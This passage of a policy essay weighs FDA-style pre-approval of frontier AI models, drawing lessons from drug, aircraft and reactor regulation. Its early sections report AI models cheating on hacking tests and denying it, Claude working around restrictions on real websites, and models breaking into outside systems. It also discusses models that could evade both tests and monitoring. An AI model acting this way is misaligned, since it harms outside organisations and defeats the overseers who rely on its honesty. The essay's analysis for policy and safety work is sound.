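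Developers would also have a reason to train their models to pass any test required for sale. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and a regulator would have to do the same. The regulator couldn't rely on asking models whether they had cheated, either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government study cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

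### Harm before release

A check at release would have come too late to prevent some of the harm that models have already done. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

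Anthropic had described more serious cases a month earlier. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the open internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A regulator that relied on the first account would have had an incomplete record.

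The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Drug law requires a check this early. Before the first human trial, a company must send its plans to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. An AI law could require similar permission before a developer connects a new model to the internet or uses it inside the company. *Certified Safe* proposes starting checks even earlier, before training.

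The earlier check would probably need less new science than a check at release, because the regulator would examine whether the test environment was sealed and monitored rather than predict how the model would behave with millions of users. But an unreleased model would still need protection from theft after testing, unlike an experimental drug shelved after a failed trial.

### Safety cases, staged release and approved processes

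Supporters of approval can accept that no single test will show a model to be safe, and require a safety case instead. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil operators, for example, must submit one to a regulator. Anthropic tried something similar in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. An internal team and METR each reviewed the argument.

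In the misalignment section of its August 2026 report, Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its evidence for the second of these includes experience with earlier models, an examination of how it trained the current ones and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic also claims that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if some misalignment existed.

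Several kinds of evidence are worth much more than one if their errors are unrelated. Suppose tests would miss a dangerous tendency one time in ten, and monitoring would miss the resulting behaviour one time in ten. Both would fail only one time in 100 if the failures were independent, but closer to one time in ten if a model that could evade the tests could usually evade the monitoring too. A regulator reviewing a safety case would therefore need to look for assumptions that support several claims. Anthropic's claim about hidden capabilities is one such assumption, because a model with undetected abilities might also evade the safeguards.

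Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in the August report after the incidents during hacking tests, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it also shows that a risk rating still depends heavily on judgement after a company has written down its argument.

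Cotra thinks it is too early for outsiders to focus on verifying safety cases, because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra would have evaluators investigate open questions about the risks and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check their conclusions. This would help build the science that approval needs, but regulators would still have to decide on applications in the meantime.

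Staged release would split the release decision into smaller steps. A developer would give the model to a few customers, watch for problems and expand access if none appeared, much as drug companies test a small group before a large one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way, though it waited only 13 days before the general release. The method suits problems common enough to appear in the first group. It is much less likely to reveal misuse, since trusted companies are less likely than others to attempt it, and it can't work for published weights, which a developer can't confine to the first group.

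Congress could also have the regulator approve the developer's process, as with the grant of inspection in the meat industry. An inspector could catch some failures without measuring a model's total risk. The Next Web reported one such failure, in which Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off.

There is a small precedent for examining companies on a schedule separate from their releases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, with the companies taking part voluntarily. Anyone judging a developer's process, including the private assessors proposed in the pending bills, would still face the gaps in the science.

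According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the main requirements of the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". These include agreed ways to measure loss of control and AI's ability to speed up its own development. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop some of these methods later with the companies it evaluates. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

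The criticism also applies to the bills in Congress, and more strongly to those with a veto. Under the SAFE draft, for example, officials would have to write standards before they knew how to test compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override state laws immediately and then spend years building the system meant to replace them. Leaving state duties in force until the federal tests worked would be safer.

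Carpenter and Ezell hoped that regulators would learn from lighter rules first, but recognised that the most severe harms might occur before regulators had finished learning and might be hard to recover from.

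## What approval systems cost and how they fail

Even a regulator with reliable tests could do more harm than good. It might delay useful products for years, let companies check their own products, or give in to pressure from the president. The history of the agencies that approve drugs, aircraft and reactors provides extensive evidence on the first two problems, and the events of 2026 provide some on the third.

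### What faster drug review achieved

Officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug but seldom for taking an extra year to approve a good one, because nobody can name the patients whom earlier approval would have saved. Critics complained from the 1970s to the 1990s that the FDA was too slow, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, drug companies pay fees so that the agency can hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. These are now six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

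Drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of that fall to the 1992 Act and its renewal, with much of the effect coming before 1997. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that the economic gains from earlier access were equivalent to saving 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It also estimates that at most about 56,000 life-years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Philipson and Sun compared the gains and losses in dollars and found a smaller difference, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a safety cost of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

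This is strong evidence against slow review but not against requiring approval, since companies still had to convince the FDA before selling anything. The evidence also covers only the delay from the FDA's review. The trials that come before an application take years, and the fees did not shorten them.

A ten-month wait would be worse for an AI developer, whose model might be out of date by the end of it. But the safety calculation is also much less reassuring for AI. Philipson and colleagues could calculate an upper limit on the harm from bad drugs because those drugs injure patients one at a time and withdrawing them stops the injuries. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for a model that might help cause a catastrophe.

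### Approvals just before a deadline

Review deadlines may also make approvals less safe. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study with two colleagues that found more safety problems among drugs the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter corrected them. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports the corrected figures: of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

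Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed cases could change the result substantially. The FDA's own statistics showed somewhat more withdrawals among the near-deadline drugs but no statistically significant difference, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready".

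*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a larger data set, first examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline for priority drugs was introduced, a drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as a drug in its fourth month was. By the eighth month, the chance had dropped nearly twelvefold. No similar pattern appeared before the deadlines.

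They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval, adjusting for the disease each one treated, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later severe warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested this may be because hurried reviewers skimp on the last stage of the work, when they settle the label and decide how to explain the risks to doctors.

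The study was observational, so the drugs approved near the deadline may have differed from the others in ways it did not measure. *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticized the study. Nardinelli had been among the FDA's defenders in 2008. Carpenter and colleagues accepted that deadlines might do more good than harm if they brought enough useful drugs to patients sooner.

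Both sets of findings can be true, because the 1992 Act paid for more reviewers and also set deadlines. The extra reviewers could have produced much of the benefit while the deadlines caused some of the harm. In their 2008 paper, as quoted by Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and colleagues recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines".

AI reviews of 30 or 45 days would be far shorter than any in these studies. If Congress set either as the deadline for approval, every decision would fall within the two-month window that Carpenter and colleagues found risky. A statute could relieve the deadline pressure by letting officials extend a review for a stated reason while a few customers used the model. It would also have to fund enough staff to finish most reviews early.

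Regulators can also save time by approving a product on preliminary evidence and demanding the rest later. The FDA does this for some drugs against serious diseases, but its follow-up has been slow. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of American drug policy, describes two failures. The agency approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because of a modest effect on tumour growth, and revoked that approval in 2011 after a trial did not show that patients lived longer. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market from 2011 to 2023 before the FDA withdrew it for lack of benefit. A conditional approval for an AI model would need an expiry date, so that the developer, not the regulator, would bear the consequences if the missing evidence never arrived.

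### Boeing's own reviewers

The Boeing 737 MAX was the worst failure of aircraft certification in recent decades. The FAA was moving quickly enough, but it had handed much of the work to Boeing. American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 people. Early in the 737 MAX programme, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

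Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail surface that controls pitch, and several FAA officials responsible for certification did not learn of the change. Pilots' manuals did not mention the software. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, and both planes crashed. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed.

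In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees who worked for the FAA inside the company. Of those who answered, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. But the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself instead of delegating it.

Congress took the MAX crashes as a sign that delegation was badly designed, so it kept the practice and tightened the rules. Since December 2020 the FAA has had to approve the individuals who act for it, and it must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical systems. A sceptic could fairly reply that agencies will nearly always delegate when the industry employs most of the experts, and that a government certificate then gives the public unwarranted confidence. After the second crash, American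 officials grounded the plane later than regulators in China and Europe did.

The private assessors in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would at least be separate companies, which improves on Boeing's arrangement. Boeing also got the MAX approved as an update to a 1960s design, and it expanded the dangerous feature after officials had first assessed it. An AI law that exempted minor updates could fail in the same way unless a government engineer could understand what had changed.

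### Who pays the reviewers

Fees, like delegation, can give an industry influence over its regulator. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money, then reports back on whether it met its deadlines. It meets with industry much more often than with the public. AI Now thinks this gives companies leverage, and expects AI developers to seek similar leverage over any agency that regulates them.

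The fees also paid for the reviewers who shortened drug-approval delays, so a legislator who wants speed without fees has to find the money elsewhere. Congress could set a levy by statute that developers owe whether or not their models pass, which would give the regulator less reason to please them. Companies can also lobby the officials who write disclosure rules or decide on export licences, and can do so with less publicity, so this kind of influence is not unique to approval systems.

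### Reactor licensing

Opponents of approval systems cite nuclear power as an industry that regulation nearly destroyed. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of labour to prepare one design for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission's technical review then took about three and a half years, ending in 2020. The first planned project to use NuScale's technology was cancelled in 2023 because of rising costs. A company in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, which has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, could afford to spend $500 million on an application, but most of its would-be competitors could not.

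Reactors are expensive for reasons beyond licensing. In 2008, the operators of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build and run two new reactors, and they received it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, and the cost rose from an estimate of about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Much of the increase came from unfinished designs, poor work that contractors had to redo and the bankruptcy of the main supplier. But safety rules also make construction more expensive, so regulation costs more than the four-year licensing process alone would suggest.

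The older licensing system had a worse defect. A utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and could spend billions before it knew whether it would get the second. On Long Island, the Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion and never sold electricity commercially, largely because local and state officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. The NRC introduced a combined licence in 1989 so that companies could settle most disputes before construction. The same problem would arise if a developer spent a billion dollars training a model and only then found out what it had to prove. *Certified Safe* proposes to reduce that risk by having the regulator scrutinise a project before training begins, though the developer would learn the exact requirements for release only during training.

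Reactor licensing comes closest to being an argument against approval itself. When utilities did not build reactors, they often burned coal, whose air pollution kills many people in an ordinary year. The NRC's job was to make reactors safe, and it had little reason to count deaths from the power plants that ran in their place. A cautious AI regulator might similarly hold back a model that would have found drugs or repaired insecure software. The best reply is that Congress can tell the regulator to count those losses. In 2024 it instructed the NRC to adopt a mission statement that took account of the benefits of nuclear power, and the FRONTIER Act's assessors would have to weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. Officials would still have an incentive to be too cautious, though, because they would get more blame for a disaster than for a missing cure.

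### Whether a regulator can be independent

Congress traditionally protected some regulators from political pressure by putting a commission in charge and letting the president remove its members only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court largely ended that option in June 2026, when it upheld President Trump's dismissal of Federal Trade Commission member Rebecca Slaughter by a 6–3 vote. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the justices overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that protected such officials. Slaughter's dismissal notice stated that she did not fit the administration's priorities and alleged no wrongdoing.

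The government's AI testing centre never had that protection, because it belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre, called CAISI until 2026, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, according to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

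In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, describes a very small organisation in some disorder. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of getting it in April, the next resigned after a few months, and nobody has filled the post permanently since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

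Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Both could happen, but the centre's secrecy is the more serious problem. If it published its results, outsiders could at least notice when a decision contradicted them.

There is already some evidence that officials may use safety powers to punish a company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but an appeals court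 upheld the Pentagon's main designation by two votes to one.

After the Slaughter ruling, an approval law would have to rely on protections other than the regulator's job security. Congress can write the standard into the statute, give developers who are refused approval a quick appeal, and require the agency to publish its test results and reasons. It can also keep civil service protection for the staff who run the tests. None of this would stop a president from replacing the agency's head with a loyalist, but a court could compare the loyalist's decision with the published evidence.

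### Cato's comparison

By the summer of 2026 some opponents of approval had begun asking for similar protections. Writing for the Cato Institute in July, Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the administration's informal vetting of models might be worse than an "FDA for AI". Londoño still thinks FDA-style approval is deeply flawed, because it invites capture and would let officials punish companies they dislike, which is particularly dangerous when the product generates speech. But the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks and work within limits set by Congress, and companies can predict roughly what it will ask for.

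Londoño found little of that in the treatment of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, when the company had to negotiate in private and nobody outside knew what would make the models safe enough to release. Londoño concluded that Congress urgently needed to set up a process by statute, with clear criteria limited to significant risks and checks on the officials who apply them.

The argument is convincing about the quality of each decision but less so about the total burden. In the two months before Londoño wrote, informal vetting had held up three models, and the longest restriction lasted under three weeks. A statute would cover every frontier model for years. A libertarian could reasonably prefer a few arbitrary decisions to hundreds of orderly ones, if the arbitrary ones stayed few. They seem less likely to stay few now that developers know what the Commerce Department can do to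 them.

Londoño did not ask for approval before every release, and a law that let officials block a model in defined circumstances would achieve most of what Londoño argued for. The argument still gives some support to an approval system, because if government is going to block models anyway, even people who oppose blocking have reason to want a published standard and a right of appeal. The statute would also need to stop agencies from blocking models informally, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do. Otherwise one agency could approve a model and another could then block it by letter.

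### Constitutional and administrative limits

Courts might require some of these protections even if Congress left them out. They are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are laws that block speech before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether an approval law for AI models would be a prior restraint. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, so the paper is written from a viewpoint sympathetic to strict rules.

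Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, along with text that people use a model to produce. They think model weights probably fall outside the First Amendment, for much the same reason that LawAI gave. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this, so they advise legislators to assume that the protection is broad. On that assumption an approval law resembles a licence to hold a parade or show a film. Courts accept such licences if the law has four safeguards:

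1. It sets clear standards for saying yes or no.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

The last safeguard conflicts with the main argument for approval, that the developer should have to prove its model safe. Congress might split the burden of proof by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and the government to justify any refusal. That would weaken approval considerably, because the government would have to approve a model when the evidence was inconclusive, as METR found it to be for Anthropic's models.

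A law does not need the safeguards if it is "content-neutral", meaning that it regulates how people communicate rather than what they communicate. A test of whether an agent breaks out of a sealed computer fits that description fairly well, since it measures conduct. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a virus is harder to defend as content-neutral, because the examiner has to read the answer. If judges treated the rule as content-based, they would ask whether it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard few laws meet.

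Mark and Scher think a rule on biological weapons could meet it. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack. They are less confident about the risk of losing control of a model, which some judges may find too speculative. That risk has probably become easier to argue in court since Mark and Scher wrote, because of the break-ins of 2026.

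Another problem is that administrative law makes rulemaking slow. Before a federal agency can issue a major rule, the White House may review the draft for up to 90 days. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take seven or eight months, on top of the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments, and a complex rule may need 180 days for comments alone. New AI models can arrive faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by early December testers were publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

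Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and courts sometimes let agencies skip public comment in an emergency, as a federal appeals court did in a case about revoking the licences of pilots who posed a security risk. But public comment lets outsiders find out what an agency plans and tell it where it is wrong, so an exemption would remove one of the checks that Londoño wants.

Frequent policy changes also carry a legal risk. The Supreme Court has ended deference to agencies' readings of their statutes, but judges may still give those readings some weight, depending partly on how thorough and consistent the agency has been. A regulator that revised its definition of a dangerous model every few months might be right each time and still look inconsistent. A statute that expressly required the regulator to keep its criteria up to date would help.

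### Open-weight models

Critics of the SAFE AI Act say it would end the release of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A regulator can approve a hosted model partly because of its filters and monitoring, but a user who has the weights can remove the filters, and nobody monitors the model on a private computer. If the law required regulators to consider what users might do to the model, a powerful open model might never be approved.

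A ban on open-weight models would be a real loss. Hospitals and law firms can run these models without sending confidential records to another company, and small businesses can adapt them cheaply. Researchers outside the big laboratories need the weights to study how models work. Open models also give customers an alternative to about five large developers, so a ban could strengthen the firms that people already suspect of wanting regulation for their own benefit.

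Supporters of approval can answer that nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, and that a check beforehand need not mean a ban. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result fell short of its own threshold for high risk. A regulator could require the same test and approve the weights if the altered model was no more dangerous than models people could already download. It could also require developers to offer a model as a hosted service for some months first, while they could still withdraw it. Smaller models would fall below the threshold for needing approval.

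The harder objection is that the best open-weight models now come from China. American law can stop companies from selling or hosting them in the United States, but it can't do much about somebody who downloads a copy from abroad. Since the Chinese models trail the American frontier by some months, refusing to let an American developer publish its weights might delay a dangerous ability by only those months. The delay could still be worthwhile, because makers of operating systems and browsers could use it to find and fix the flaws the model would exploit.

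### Competition with China

Opponents of approval also warn that any delay helps China catch up. How much it would help depends on what the developer may do while it waits. Suppose a company releases three models a year and each review takes 45 days. If its researchers can keep using the new model and start on the next one, each release arrives 45 days late but the company's research hardly slows. If nobody may use the model internally or train its successor until the review ends, the company loses 135 days a year, more than a third of its time. The proposals that would do most about accidents inside laboratories, *Certified Safe* and the SAFE draft, are also the ones that could slow research in this way.

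Mark and Scher argue that approval could help the United States compete by keeping American developers from handing valuable technology to rivals. Approval could plausibly limit the publication of model weights and, if the regulator requires good security, their theft. It is less likely to protect hosted models, which foreign companies could query and imitate as easily after approval as before.

Since 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Hundreds of services have done so, and Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones. But reviewers have concentrated on political content, which is much easier to check than whether a model can hack into a power station.
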